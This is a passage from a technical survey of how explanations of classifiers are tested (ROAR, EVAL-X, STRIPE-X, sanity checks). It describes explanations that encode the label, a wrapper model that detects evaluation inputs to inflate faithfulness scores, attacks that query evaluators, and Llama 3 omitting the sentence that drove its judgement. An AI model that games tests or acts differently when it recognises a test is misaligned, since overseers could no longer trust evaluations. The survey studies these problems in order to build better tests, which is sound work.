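| Always c | No | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

ROAR gives the encoding explanation the best possible score. Removing the relevant bit leaves only c and a bit that has no influence on the label. The value of c indicates which bit mattered, but it doesn't help predict the label without that bit. ROAR is therefore not a weak detector. Any test that isn't a weak detector isn't a strong one either, because it gives some encoding explanation a score that no other explanation can beat.

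The real FRESH fails for another reason. Its classifier trains on the explainer's selections, so it learns that the bit it receives will match the label 90% of the time, without needing to know whether that bit is a or b. The encoding explanation then scores −0.33, the same as full information.

EVAL-X is a weak detector. Puli and colleagues prove that the gap between an explanation's score and the best possible one is

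average of KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) )

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. An explanation with the best score must therefore show values that predict the label as well as the whole input does. Nothing about the label is left for the choice of features to reveal, so the explanation can't encode. In the table, the encoding explanation does fall short of the best score, by 0.11. But it beats both explanations that always show the same bit, neither of which encodes, so EVAL-X is not a strong detector.

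Even weak detection can disappear if the tester reports accuracy instead of log-probabilities. When EVAL-X is given a = 1, it predicts that the label is 1. Under the encoding explanation, this prediction is right 90% of the time, as often as with full information. Puli and colleagues also found equal scores in simulations, for both accuracy and AUROC. Jethani and colleagues reported those two measures, which may partly explain why the missing switches were so hard to see in their scores.

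### Charging for the hidden information

Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α · φ

φ = average of I(E_S ; y | x_S)

E_S is the selection indicator from the definition of encoding, and I is mutual information. The quantity φ is the average amount of information about the label that the selection itself adds to the values of the selected features. It is zero if and only if the explanation doesn't encode.

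When a is 1 in the three-bit example, the probability of 0.7 becomes 0.9 if the explainer selected a and 0.5 if it did not, and the two cases are equally common. With H(p) for the uncertainty of an event that has probability p,

φ = H(0.7) − ½ · H(0.9) − ½ · H(0.5)

φ = 0.611 − 0.163 − 0.347 ≈ 0.102

The other possible values give the same result by symmetry. Puli and colleagues use α = 20, which lowers the encoding explanation's score to about −0.44 − 2.04 = −2.48. The other three explanations keep their EVAL-X scores because their φ is zero.

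The score also has a natural threshold, below which an explanation must encode, provided that the estimates are right. If an explanation doesn't encode, its values can only help to predict the label, so it can't score lower than a guess made without any features. For two equally common labels, that guess scores −0.69.

A score above −0.69 is less conclusive. In the three-bit example any α above about 2.5 would have been enough, but a weaker code needs a larger α. For instance, an explanation with an EVAL-X score of −0.44 and a φ of 0.01 scores −0.64 with α = 20, so it is not flagged. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, some α ranks the two correctly. They don't prove that a single α works for every pair, so calling STRIPE-X a strong detector is a little generous once α is fixed.

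To estimate φ, they train a second network to predict whether the explainer made a particular selection. The network receives the values of the features in that selection, sometimes with the label and sometimes without. If the label improves its predictions, the selection and the label share information that the values don't contain.

### Cats, dogs and a limit of one patch

Puli and colleagues also ran the tests on their images in which a coloured patch decides which of two animals determines the label. Each image has four patches, two coloured ones and two animals. They scored five hand-built explanations on 10,000 test images, again with higher scores being better:

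| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A coloured patch whose position gives the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best matches the predicted label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The relevant animal only | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

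As the theory predicts, ROAR can't distinguish two of the encoding explanations from the correct one, EVAL-X ranks the same two above a harmless constant explanation, and only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69.

They then trained REAL-X to select one patch. On every image in the dataset, it chose the relevant animal and left out the colour, which is encoding. In a simulation where it could select only one feature, it encoded on at least 80% of inputs.

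This looks hard to square with the earlier experiments, where REAL-X selected the switch every time. The difference is that Jethani and colleagues charged REAL-X for each feature but set no limit. In the three-bit example, its objective comes to

the relevant bit and c: −0.325 − 2λ

the relevant bit only: −0.441 − λ

Showing c improves the predictor's score by 0.116, so REAL-X should include c as long as the penalty λ is below 0.116. If REAL-X can select only one feature, the relevant bit is the best choice. A heavy penalty has the same effect as this limit. When λ is between 0.116 and about 0.252, the encoding explanation scores best on the objective, even though REAL-X is allowed to select more features. Above about 0.252, showing nothing scores better.

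On the synthetic data, Jethani and colleagues chose the penalty λ that gave the best accuracy, which was 0.05 or 0.1, near the bottom of the range they tried. On the digits and X-rays, they chose the smallest selection that kept accuracy within 5% of the full model's. That rule favours heavier penalties, so REAL-X may not have kept every switch in the images, even though it did in the synthetic data. It is least reliable at keeping switches when explanations are short, and users tend to want short explanations.

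### Words selected by a language model

Explanations that don't come from a masking network can also encode. In 2024, Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge made-up film reviews and list the words behind each judgement. Every review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. A second sentence either ended the review or gave an instruction to swap the adjectives, so it determined which adjective applied to the film.

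On more than 70% of the data, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence. If the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow", it selected only "hollow". When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent", so its explanations don't show readers what caused the change.

For the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 of the 10,000 reviews, the EVAL-X score was −0.497, well above −0.69. Only the penalty, based on an estimated φ of 0.114, indicated a problem, lowering the STRIPE-X score to −2.78.

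The prompt may have encouraged the omission. It instructed Llama 3 to include all the words it had looked at, but also to select as few words as possible. Its worked examples explained that the second sentence decides which adjective applies, which should have led the model to read that sentence. The 70% comes from one model, one prompt and an artificial kind of review, and language models have changed a great deal since, so it is not an estimate for current ones.

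### When the evaluator is wrong

The guarantees for EVAL-X and STRIPE-X assume perfect evaluators. Puli and colleagues show that an imperfect evaluator can give a perfect score to explanations that contain nothing relevant. In their example, the label is 1 when exactly one of two bits, x₂ and x₃, is 1, while x₁ and x₄ are pure noise. A faulty evaluator always predicts 1 when given only x₁ and 0 when given only x₄. An explainer can then compute the label from x₂ and x₃, and show only x₁ when the label is 1 and only x₄ when it is 0. An explainer trained to raise its EVAL-X score might find such faults.

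Training EVAL-X on coin-flip masks is likely to make it less reliable on sparse explanations. An image of a digit has 784 pixels, so a random training mask keeps about 392 of them and almost never fewer than 340. A mask that keeps one pixel, or even 40, is very different from those used in training. EVAL-X was supposed to avoid unfamiliar inputs, but in practice a sparse explanation can be one. This hardly matters for L2X, because 11.4% is about the accuracy to expect from a single pixel. For INVASE, and for short explanations in general, the evaluator could easily underestimate how much information the selected features contain.

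For STRIPE-X, Puli and colleagues train the evaluator on the explainer's own selections, but assign those selections to inputs at random. This keeps the masks at a realistic size while breaking the link between mask and label. It seems clearly better than using masks chosen by coin flip, though the evaluator must be retrained whenever the explainer's selections change.

Even so, the cats-and-dogs scores contain sizeable errors. The colour and the relevant animal completely determine the label, so a perfect evaluator would score the explanation that keeps both at 0, not −0.34. The network evidently couldn't always tell a cat from a dog in a 32-by-32-pixel patch.

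The estimate of φ was further off. For the explanation that shows only the relevant animal, the two scores in the table imply a φ of (0.87 − 0.41) / 20 = 0.023. If the network could recognise every animal, and cats and dogs were equally common, the true value would be

φ = H(0.75) − ½ · H(1) − ½ · H(0.5) ≈ 0.216

which is about nine times as large. STRIPE-X raised the alarm anyway, but only because α was large. With α = 10 the explanation would have scored −0.64 and passed. Puli and colleagues could see that 20 was high enough because they had built the encoding explanations themselves, and someone testing an unknown explainer can't check this. A very large α is no solution, since it would also magnify small errors in φ and condemn explanations that don't encode.

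An evaluator's error can sometimes be detected without knowing the right answer. No selection can beat the whole input under a correct evaluator, so if a short explanation does, the evaluator must be wrong. Puli and colleagues mention an experiment on retinal images in which a short explanation beat the whole input.

### The evaluator is not the explained model

Even if every estimate were perfect, the score would describe what the evaluator can do with the selected features, which may have little to do with what the explained model does. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses ROAR to compare explanations of image classifiers, notes that because ROAR measures a series of retrained models, it is more a guide to the key features of the dataset than to one particular model.

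As a partial answer, Puli and colleagues suggest replacing the recorded labels with the model's own predictions when the goal is to explain the model rather than the data. EVAL-X then measures how well the selected features predict the model's output, including its mistakes. This is better for a hospital that wants to know why its classifier flagged an X-ray, because the classifier may have been wrong.

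A separately trained evaluator doesn't show which of two features the classifier uses when both carry the same information, like the polar bears and the snow. If the classifier detects only snow, a mask that keeps only the bear would still get a perfect EVAL-X score, and STRIPE-X would find no encoding of the label to penalise. FRESH avoids this problem only because its evaluator is the model that people use.

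To find the mistake, the tester has to query the classifier itself, for example by putting the bear on bare ground and checking whether the prediction changes.

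## Deliberate attempts to raise the scores

Another way to judge a test is to try to get a high score without improving the explanation. If that is easy, a high score is weak evidence for any explanation, even one that wasn't tuned to raise the score. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tried this on two widely used sets of scores for explanations of text models, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

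The simplest way to raise the scores is to highlight the whole input. A mask of all ones, for example, does well on sufficiency. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) discusses a score for language models' explanations of their own answers. The score depends on whether the explanation mentions the inserted words that changed the answer, so an explanation that repeats the whole input always gets a perfect 1. Hsia and colleagues fixed the length of most of their explanations, which rules out this trick, and still raised the scores.

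### A wrapper that recognises the test

Their first target was comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as used in ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both. The model's confidence on the whole text, c, then raises one score and lowers the other, so it cancels out of the sum:

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = confidence on the highlighted words alone − confidence on the remaining words

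The sum therefore can't exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the model assigns its label a probability of 1 given the highlighted words alone and 0 given the rest.

Ordinary models rarely behave like that, so Hsia and colleagues put a wrapper around the model to make it do so. The wrapper contains a detector, a second BERT model trained to recognise whether its input is a whole text, only the highlighted words, or only the remainder. For the two kinds of partial text, the detector also has to work out which label the model had predicted. With two labels, that makes five cases. The wrapper then follows three rules:

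- If the input is a whole text, pass it to the original model.
- If it is the highlighted words from a text with predicted label y, report a confidence of 1 in y.
- If it is the remainder of such a text, report a confidence of 0 in y and 1 in some other label.

In the paper's example, a model is 70% confident that a short film review is positive and 40% confident when the highlighted words are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper changes the 40% to 0 and leaves the confidence on the full review at 70%, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7.

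The explained model was also a BERT, and each explanation consisted of the 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a method ranked highest. The table gives scores before and after adding the wrapper, for film reviews (Movies) and for the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ:

| Highlights chosen by | Movies, comprehensiveness | Movies, sum | BoolQ, comprehensiveness | BoolQ, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
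| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.07 → 0.80 | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.04 → 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.18 → 0.74 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 1.00 |
| Chance | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

With the wrapper, random highlights scored far above the best real method without it. The two random entries are identical, so one is probably a copying error, and the Movies entry looks like the wrong one. Attention's 0.89 means that the model's average confidence on whole reviews was at least about 0.89, so sufficiency could be at most about 0.11, but the random entry implies 0.12. The finding doesn't depend on that entry, because on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.04 to 0.91.

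Sufficiency was harder to inflate. For attention on Movies, it rose only from −0.11 to −0.09, partly because the model was already 86% confident on the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues report that the wrapper raised this confidence to 100%, but that can't be true of every review, because sufficiency would then be 1 − c, which is never negative. The detector's mistakes probably explain the discrepancy. The detector was right 93.3% of the time for attention on Movies, and 99.8% of the time for LIME on BoolQ, where the sum reached its maximum.

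The model's F1 score on whole texts stayed the same on Movies and BoolQ. On FEVER and another dataset it fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector misclassified some whole texts as partial. Explanations based on attention or gradients also stay the same, since they come from the whole text. LIME's explanations might change, because LIME runs the model on texts with words missing, and the wrapper could react to those.

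The highlighted words play no larger part in the wrapped model's verdict on the whole review than they did before wrapping, despite the higher scores. The wrapped model's answer does change when those words are removed, but this is because the wrapper detects the test. The score is based entirely on the model's output on damaged texts, which a model can process differently from ordinary ones.

### Optimising an explanation for a frozen model

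According to Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, raising the scores is much less harmful if the model stays fixed. They ask why anyone would use LIME or gradients, if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure an explanation's quality, instead of searching directly for the explanation with the best score. They ran this search for a frozen RoBERTa model that classifies film-review sentences, which average 19 words.

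The search builds a ranking one word at a time. It tries each word as the most important, keeps the 100 best choices, tries each remaining word in second place, keeps the 100 best pairs, and so on. This is practical because both scores are averages over the steps of removing or restoring words, so a partial ranking already has a partial score. The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME and 0.218 for a random ranking, and took slightly less time than LIME.

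Zhou and Shah then tested whether the search had raised its score by exploiting the model's unusual reactions to particular word combinations. If it had, shuffling the ranking slightly should ruin the score. When they added random noise to the ranks, the search's scores fell a little faster than those of other methods but remained the best. The search also did well on a score it had not optimised. Removing words in its order changed the model's decision after 25.2% of the words on average, against 28.1% for LIME.

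Zhou and Shah also trained models on texts with random labels and planted clues, so the original words were useless for prediction. When the clue was a single word, the search found it every time. When the clue was a whole sentence, added only to texts of one class, 92% of the search's top-ranked words belonged to it, against 84% for LIME. When both classes had such sentences, the figures fell to 67% for the search and 72% for LIME. They conclude that there is at most slight overfitting to the model.

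This is decent evidence that optimising a score doesn't automatically make an explanation worse. It may not apply to soft masks, because the search can only rank whole words and can't make the tiny adjustments that adversarial masks rely on.

Zhou and Shah also point out that planted clues test an explainer differently from comprehensiveness. Anyone with access to the model can compute comprehensiveness, so an explainer can optimise for it, whereas only the tester knows where a clue was planted. They also prove that occlusion, which removes one word at a time and records the change, always gets the best possible result on two other published scores, so neither result could count as independent evidence for occlusion.

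Some newer methods are designed to optimise the scores. *DeepFaith* (2025) defines an ideal mask, with weights between 0 and 1, and proves that under certain conditions this mask gets the best possible result on ten scores at once, including deletion and insertion. Because DeepFaith, like some other explainers, is trained on what the tests measure, good results on those ten scores would add little evidence about which inputs the model uses.

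### Two ways to game EVAL-X

EVAL-X scores should be harder to inflate than ERASER scores, since EVAL-X's designers meant it to expose encoding. Hsia and colleagues considered encoding detected if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10% below the model's, and they found two ways to keep the gap smaller than that on the Movies dataset.

The first method needs only word counts. For each word, it divides how often the word appears in texts with one label by how often it appears in texts with the other. To explain a prediction, it takes the model's answer and lists the words in the text with the highest ratios for that answer.

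Suppose "tedious" appears in 12% of negative reviews and 2% of positive ones, while "moving" appears in 15% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. When a review contains both words, the method does prediction encoding by showing "tedious" if the model's label is negative and "moving" if it is positive. If the two labels are equally common, a good evaluator would give the matching label a probability of 86% in the first case and 75% in the second, so its prediction would match the model's in both.

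The model itself was right on 92.5% of the reviews. The evaluator's accuracy, averaged over five training runs, depended on how many tokens it received:

| Tokens shown | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 92.4 |

EVAL-X therefore detected the method at one and five tokens, but not at ten or more. At ten tokens the result was close to the limit and varied by about five points between runs, so some evaluators would probably have detected it.

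Many of the listed words do indicate the label, and the model may well have used some of them. But the method would list the same words for any two models that gave the same answer, even if one used the whole review and the other used only its length. A high score therefore can't show that the explanation is based on how the model reached its answer.

The second way is to query the evaluator. An attacker with access to its weights can get the model's answer, run the evaluator on each token separately, and show any one token for which the evaluator gives the same answer, even if that token is a comma. As long as each input has such a token, the evaluator's accuracy matches the model's exactly.

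Keeping the evaluator secret helps only partly, because anyone with the training data can train copies of it. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies, which voted on which tokens to show and which label those tokens implied. With one token, the real evaluator was right 84.0% of the time and the voted predictions 89.0%. With ten tokens, the accuracies were 80.0% and 92.5%, which counts as detection, but the method went undetected again with 50 or more tokens. These figures come from a single evaluator. When the attacker used one copy instead of four, the evaluator's accuracy with one token averaged 82.1% but varied by 11 points between evaluators.

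One token can sway the evaluator partly because it was trained on inputs whose tokens were kept or dropped by coin flip, which rarely leaves so few. Ellinson and colleagues suspect the same weakness in REAL-X. They attribute its relatively poor predictions on artificial data to inputs with few remaining features, which differ from those it was trained on.

### What the optimum guarantees

Puli and colleagues introduced the idea of weak detection to study this kind of attack. They proved that, under certain conditions, no explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score encodes. The results on Movies don't contradict this theorem, because those conditions didn't hold in the attacks.

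One of them is that the explainer can show as much of the text as it needs. The best possible score is the score of the whole text, and an explainer with no length limit can always reach it by showing everything. Ten words from a long review usually can't, so the best ten-word explanation falls short of the optimum, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it encodes. In the three-bit example, the best explanation that shows only one bit does encode. The guarantee still covers a short explanation if a few features hold all the information about the label, as a planted word can, but users normally can't know that in advance.

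The theorem also concerns log-probabilities, whereas Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC. The difference matters a lot for the second attack. Imagine that the evaluator gives "positive" a probability of 0.52 when it sees "the" and 0.48 when it sees "a". An attacker could show "the" whenever the model answers positive and "a" whenever it answers negative. If the model is right 92.5% of the time, so is the evaluator, and the explanation passes. The log-probability score is

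0.925 · ln 0.52 + 0.075 · ln 0.48 = −0.66

That is hardly better than the −0.69 of a guess made without seeing any words. An evaluator that was 92.5% confident in every answer, and right that often, would score −0.27, so scoring by log-probability would make this attack detectable. An attacker could respond by choosing the tokens that make the evaluator most confident, and the word-count method already does something similar. Log-probabilities are clearly the better choice, but how much they would have reduced the success of either attack on Movies is uncertain.

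STRIPE-X is meant to address this problem by subtracting a penalty for encoding. It may be hard to use here because it has to estimate how the label affects the chance of each particular selection, and a set of ten positions chosen from one long review will almost never recur in another.

### Changing the model or exploiting the objective

The two sets of attacks threaten different people. The wrapper works only if someone alters the model, so it might threaten a hospital that buys a classifier and its explanations together, with advertised scores, but not one that freezes its own classifier, trains an explainer for it and runs its own tests.

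Testing random highlights would probably reveal a wrapper in that case. Deleting a random tenth of the words seldom reverses an ordinary model's prediction. But a detector trained to spot texts missing a tenth of their words may well react to random deletions too, and the model would then appear to depend on whichever words the tester removed.

By contrast, the attacks on EVAL-X can happen without anyone intending them. An explainer's training loss rewards any selection that leads the network receiving it to predict the right label, whether the selection supplies evidence or exploits the network's mistakes. REAL-X is especially similar to the attack with copies, in which an attacker deliberately searches for features that make copies of the evaluator give the right label. The REAL-X predictor is in effect another copy, and the explainer learns such features by gradient descent.

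A good score from a network trained in the same way therefore can't distinguish exploits from real evidence, since both make the predictor give the right label. This doesn't show that REAL-X's selections are mostly exploits. The size penalty makes the problem worse because it favours short selections, which the theorem usually doesn't cover and which were rare in the predictor's training. REAL-X's encoding on the images of cats and dogs arose without a deliberate attack.

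Freezing the model rules out the wrapper, because the explainer can't train the model to read a code or detect a test. But the explainer can still inflate its scores by finding inputs to which the model responds too strongly, as adversarial masks do.

### Using an attacker during training

Joint training has a related weakness, and *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses an attack to find and reduce it. In one example, the explainer selected only a full stop from a positive beer review. Full stops are no more common in positive reviews than in negative ones, but if the explainer selects them mainly from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat them as a sign of a positive review.

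Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on a random 10% of each text to show how readily predictors learn such patterns. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorised its fragments. The experiment shows how flexible a predictor is, but not that an explainer had encoded anything.

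Their attack adds a third network, the attacker, which also selects words but is trained to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned to associate full stops with positive reviews, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. The predictor is then trained to give both answers equal probability on whatever the attacker selects.

This training might seem to punish real evidence too, since a negative review can contain a kind word. The difference lies in how often the attacker can find it. Suppose the explainer shows a certain pattern for every positive review, and the attacker finds it in a fraction p of an equal number of negative ones. The predictor sees it with a target of 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so its best answer is

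(1 + 0.5p) / (1 + p)

For a full stop, p is close to 1 and the answer is 0.75. For a phrase of praise that appears in only a fifth as many negative reviews, the answer is 0.92. Real evidence allows more confident predictions, so training tends to favour keeping it.

The attacker succeeded very often against an ordinary predictor on the beer reviews, but its success rate fell to around 50% with the defence. Some of its success against the ordinary predictor may have come from genuine criticism in favourable reviews rather than from meaningless patterns. The defence also improved overlap with the words people had marked in all nine beer-review comparisons with the basic method, by 0.9 to 9.0 points of F1. That is evidence of plausibility, and each comparison used only one random seed.

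Other recent attacks target the explanation instead of the score. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) measures both how well an attack misleads the classifier and how closely it can steer a soft mask towards a pattern the attacker chose. A user could then see a convincing mask for a manipulated prediction. A test of average faithfulness on ordinary inputs could easily miss this, because the attack affects only the inputs the attacker targets.

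Liu and colleagues' defence might also help when an explainer leaves out a switch feature, although they don't test this. In the troponin example, when a patient's heart scan is the image that matters and the chest X-ray points to the wrong answer, the attacker could select the X-ray. The predictor would then have to make less confident predictions from any image that arrives without the blood test, so the explainer would benefit from including the test.

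## Changing the model and asking people

Photographers usually put the subject near the middle of the picture, so an explainer trained on many photographs can do well by marking the middle every time. Phang and colleagues included a mask like this as a control. It kept a central box covering about half of every image and used no information about the picture or the classifier. They scored it with Dabkowski and Gal's test, which gives the classifier an enlarged crop of the highlighted region:

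score = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log p

Here a is the share of the image inside the crop, p is the probability of the true class, and lower is better. The central box scored −0.09, while Phang and colleagues' preferred explainer for a frozen classifier scored 0.04 on the same images. A test that queries the explained model can therefore give a better score to a mask that does not depend on that model. A more direct check is to change the model and see whether the mask changes too.

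### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests that alter the model. In the first, the tester replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new explanation with the original. In the second, the tester trains a new copy of the model on data with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. An explanation that looks the same for the normal model and the altered one can't depend on what the normal model learned.

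They compared explanations mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed a lot when the weights were random. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that draws crisp outlines, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no model.

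Judging the maps by eye was unreliable. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, although the rank correlation of the signed values had already fallen to about zero.

The result can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images with several objects and compares models trained to recognise different ones. Guided Backpropagation passes this version of the check because its maps highlight the object that determines the label.

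Passing is also weak evidence, since a mask of random noise would change every time and pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to the maps of a vision transformer called HiT, finds low similarity, and takes this to suggest that the model uses the highlighted regions. That conclusion is too strong, because low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way, and they could still highlight the wrong regions.

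### Rerunning or retraining the explainer

Adebayo and colleagues did not test trained explainers. A gradient method has no parameters of its own, so the tester runs it again on the altered model. With a trained explainer, the tester can either rerun the existing explainer or train a new one, which test different things.

Rerunning a finished explainer after changing the model tests whether its masks respond to the change. The explainers in L2X, INVASE and REAL-X read only the input, so their masks cannot change when the explained model is scrambled. The masks may still have been right for the original model, but a hospital that updates its classifier and keeps the old explainer will get explanations of a model it no longer uses.

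Other explainers, such as Phang and colleagues', read the classifier's internal activations. Scrambling the classifier also scrambles these activations, so the mask will almost certainly change, even if the explainer was only using them to detect objects. Phang and colleagues' explainer does not read the classifier's final layer, which turns the last activations into class scores. Scrambling only that layer would make the classifier's answers random but leave the mask unchanged.

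Retraining the explainer tests whether the training procedure finds different features when the model uses different features. Take the earlier classifier σ(2x₁ + x₂) with the input (1.5, −1, 3), for which the best mask was (1, 0, 0). If the classifier is changed to σ(2x₃ + x₂) and the loss stays the same, the best mask becomes about (0, 0, 0.86), so a well-trained new explainer keeps the third feature instead of the first. The old explainer, if it reads only the input, still returns (1, 0, 0).

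Retraining needs a control, because two explainers trained on the same model from different random starting points will also differ somewhat. A difference between explainers trained on different models is evidence that the model matters only if it is larger than the difference between repeated runs on the same model.

A fully random network is a poor replacement here. It probably gives much the same output for every picture, so an explainer that is penalised for each pixel it keeps can drop nearly all of them. The mask changes a great deal, but the tester learns little about how the explainer treats a working model. A better replacement is an equally accurate classifier that is known to use other evidence, such as one that recognises polar bears by the animal instead of the snow. If the new explainer marks the same region as the old one, at least one of them is wrong. If nobody knows what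 evidence the two classifiers use, similar masks may just mean that both use the same evidence.

LTX combines the two cases. Its explainer is a copy of the explained model's backbone that LTX tunes on each image. If the model changed, the copy would still hold the old weights, and only the tuning could reflect the change. Retraining from scratch would also change the copy, so a different mask might come from the new starting weights rather than the training objective. Starting both explainers from the same backbone would separate these effects. Barkan and colleagues report only tests that black out pixels, with no randomisation test.

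The closest result for masks from 2026 is Trędowicz and colleagues' comparison of two networks. SEAMS optimises each mask from scratch, so rerunning it amounts to retraining. Its masks overlapped far more between runs on one network than between the two networks, so they clearly depended on the network. This rules out a fixed central mask but not an adversarial one, which would also be specific to its network.

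### One classifier or a changing pool

Some explainers are meant to work for many classifiers at once. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, trained one to remove whatever any good classifier could use. With S(m, f) for how well the mask m removes the evidence that classifier f needs, less a charge for the size of the mask, the two objectives are

fixed classifier: maximise S(m, f)

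changing pool: maximise the average of S(m, f) over many classifiers f

In practice, they keep training the classifier on complete and masked images, and store copies of it as it trains. At each step, the explainer has to confuse either the newest classifier or an older copy. Phang and colleagues used the same approach with a pool of 30 copies, but their explainer also had to keep enough of the image for the classifier to recognise the object.

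Both papers measured localisation error. They drew the smallest box around the largest connected region of the mask and counted an error if it didn't match a box that people had drawn around the object. Two boxes match if their shared area is more than half of the total area they cover. These are the errors on ImageNet's validation images:

| Explainer | Fixed classifier | Changing pool |
|---|---|---|
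| Żołna and colleagues | 53.5% | 36.1% |
| Phang and colleagues | 39.7% | 35.8% |

In Phang and colleagues' experiments, which used a different set of images, drawing the box around the whole image gave an error of 50.9%. Żołna and colleagues' fixed-classifier explainer was therefore probably no better at finding objects than a mask that keeps everything. The pool's advantage shrinks from 17 points to 4 in Phang and colleagues' paper, so much of it may have come from the weaker objective that Żołna and colleagues used with the fixed classifier.

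Part of the improvement suggests better faithfulness. When Żołna and colleagues removed the regions marked by the fixed-classifier explainer, most other classifiers failed. But filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels raised accuracy dramatically, so the masks had left much of the evidence in place and were probably adversarial. Filling the gaps left by the pool explainer's masks didn't raise accuracy, presumably because a pattern tuned to one classifier's weaknesses is less likely to work on 30 classifiers.

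The rest of the improvement can make the mask less informative about any one model. Żołna and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every image is two identical copies of a picture side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy, another uses only the right, and they are equally accurate. An explainer trained on just one of them should mark the half that classifier uses, but an explainer trained on a pool containing both has to mark both halves. The resulting mask covers all the useful evidence, but a user can't tell from it which half their own classifier uses.

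The same thing happens when a classifier recognises a dog by its face. A mask that marks only the face may be faithful, but the box around it is too small and counts as an error. A pool of classifiers that use the ears, the legs and the tail pushes the mask towards the whole animal, which matches the box that people drew.

Żołna and colleagues want this result. They argue that in medical images, for example, it is important to indicate everything that could influence a diagnosis, including parts a given classifier ignores. The goal is sensible, but such a mask describes the images, so Phang and colleagues doubt that it can explain one particular classifier.

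Results from Żołna and colleagues suggest that an explainer can localise objects well without knowing much about a classifier's decisions. They trained a classifier and an explainer on 800 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The localisation error was 37.4% to 38.0% on groups of classes from training, and 37.9% to 40.0% on groups that neither network had seen. The classifier had no correct answer to give for the unseen classes, yet the explainer still found the objects. The explainer seems to have learned what objects look like in general, although the classifier may also have used those objects to reach its wrong answers.

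Phang and colleagues trained a pool explainer on only ten images per class, and its error was 38.5%, less than 3 percentage points above that of the fully trained version. The explainer was a two-layer network that took the classifier's activations as input, so the classifier had apparently already done most of the processing needed to locate the object. Phang and colleagues say researchers should reconsider the measures they use to evaluate these masks because of this result.

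Randomisation tests don't expose the problem with pool explainers. Phang and colleagues compared masks for a normal classifier with masks for one trained on shuffled labels:

| Explainer | Rank correlation | Similarity of edge directions | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Changing pool | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

They also scrambled the classifier's layers one after another, and the masks became less and less similar. They conclude that both explainers pass. But they consider one of the two potentially inadequate for explaining a specific classifier, so passing can't establish that an explainer is suited to that job. They don't say whether they retrained the explainers for these tests. If they only reran them, the masks would have changed just because the activations did. The similarity of edge directions, around 0.5, is also hard to interpret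 without knowing what two unrelated masks would score.

### What the radiologists judged

Localisation scores compare a mask with boxes that people drew in advance. Jethani and colleagues asked experts to judge the explanations themselves. They picked 50 chest X-rays at random from their test set and showed two radiologists what each of four methods had selected, in random order. The radiologists judged which selections provided enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart, and ranked the four from best to worst, with ties allowed. The average ranks were:

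| REAL-X | BASE-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 2.29 | 2.85 | 3.57 |

An average of 1.08 over 100 rankings means REAL-X came first, alone or tied, at least 92 times. With only two judges, the study can't show how widely radiologists would agree, but the preference is too consistent to be due to chance.

The radiologists judged whether a doctor could make the diagnosis from the selected patches, which measures usefulness and plausibility. They could not know what the model relied on. If a classifier had recognised enlarged hearts from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of the image, a faithful mask would have selected that corner and been ranked last. A fixed box around the heart would probably have ranked well whatever the classifier did, but the study did not include this control. The methods could also select different amounts of the image, and a larger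 selection makes diagnosis easier.

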